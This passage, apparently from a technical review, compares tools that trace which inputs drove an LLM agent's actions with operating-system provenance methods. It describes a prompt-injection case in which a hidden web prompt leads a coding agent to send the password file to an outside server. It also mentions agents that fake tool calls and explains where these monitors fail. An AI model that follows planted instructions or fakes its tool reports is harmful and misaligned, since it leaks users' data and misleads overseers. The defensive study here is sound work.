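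AttriGuard partly avoids this problem by rewriting all the outside text at once. This can show that something in the text drove the action, but not which page. An investigator could then restore the original text of half the pages at a time and continue searching within the half that brings the action back. If one page was responsible, this would take about seven rounds for 80 pages. The search would fail if the action needed two pages that ended up in different halves.

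### Checking whether an action has support

Investigators can also ask whether the record justifies an action at all. ProvenanceGuard, which She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, designed for agents that misunderstand their users, has a model check three things before an action runs:

- Does the tool suit the task? If the user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
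- Can the values come from the record? An amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
- Is this the only reasonable action? If the user says only to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay or refuse, so it should ask.

She and her colleagues compared this with asking a model whether an action was aligned with the user's request. They used 11 models and two collections of agent runs.

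| Runs | Result measured | Simple question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 misaligned, Agent-SafetyBench | Wrongly allowed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| 62 misaligned, WorkBench | Wrongly allowed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| 34 aligned, Agent-SafetyBench | Wrongly stopped | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 326 successful, WorkBench | Stopped | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The large gain on Agent-SafetyBench comes from runs in which the user's request was incomplete, the problem the third check targets. The rise in wrongly stopped runs wasn't statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase. Each case took 3.6 model calls on average and cost about one cent.

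An investigator has good reason to look more closely at an action that has no path of support. An existing path is weaker evidence, because a web page may contain the same figure as the email even though the agent got the figure elsewhere. The check also counts earlier tool results as evidence, so an address that an attacker planted on a page could pass. She and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of scope.

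ProvenanceGuard does not check values that the model is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. In the pipeline, the email body is the part that combines material from all the web pages. ProvenanceGuard checks each action against the agent's own plan, so it can approve a step that makes sense within a mistaken plan.

### Joining model traffic to system events

An agent's own trace usually stops at the tool call. If the agent runs a shell command, the trace shows the command and its output but may not show which files the command read or which programs it started. The operating system can log those events, but its log doesn't include the model's instructions.

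Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, record both. Their tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. It copies messages between the agent and the model where they pass through the encryption library in readable form, and it logs events such as process starts, file opens and network connections. It then joins the two records using three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the agent started the process, directly or through other processes.
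- **Time:** the event happened soon after a response from the model, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Content:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

In one test, a project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read the computer's password file and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37 that covered the whole attack, and a second model identified it as an attack. Across three coding tasks, the tool added an average of 2.9% to running time. Zheng and colleagues' case studies don't measure how often the joins are wrong.

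Because AgentSight records from outside the agent's code, it could also expose faked tool calls like those METR found.

But the join leads back to ordinary processes, where dependency explosion can recur. Suppose the model tells the agent to run a script that reads three saved web pages and writes a draft. All three clues correctly connect the response to the script. Inside the script, however, the log records only three reads followed by a write, so the conservative rule links the draft to every page. To narrow down the draft's sources, the investigator would need execution partitioning, taint tracking or replay, as for any other program.

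Long-running programs are harder still to trace to a single response. If the agent started a web server an hour ago, ancestry connects the server to the agent but not to a particular turn, and the server's current activity may fall outside the time window for the response that caused it. Time windows can also overlap. If two responses arrive 200 milliseconds apart, a file opened 100 milliseconds after the second may fall within both windows. Content can then show which response caused the file to be opened only if the file's name appears in one of them.

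Files can also carry influence between agents. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a tool that follows a file from the process that wrote it to an unrelated process that reads it later, a link that AgentSight doesn't explicitly make. An investigator needs this link to trace an attack through the pipeline's notes file. But it also connects the reading process to earlier writers whose notes that process never used.

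### Agent methods and their operating-system counterparts

| Agent method | Closest operating-system method | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for each job | A new process or unit for each request | Stored memory and messages can carry earlier inputs into the new context |
| FIDES | Taint tracking | Labels can't follow data through the model, so each output takes the labels of everything the model read |
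| CaMeL | Taint tracking inside a program | The model has to write the program before it sees the data |
| Query-conditioned attribution | Ranking methods such as DepImpact | The ranking depends on the question and on how a substitute model reacts |
| AttriGuard | LDX | LDX can hold most other differences between runs constant, but a model's outputs can still vary by chance |
| ProvenanceGuard | No close match; MCI also looks for known paths from inputs to outputs | MCI learns its paths by testing programs, while ProvenanceGuard relies on a model's judgment of what supports an action |
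| AgentSight | OmegaLog, which joins application logs to system calls | OmegaLog knows the process and thread behind each log message, while AgentSight has to infer which response led to each event |
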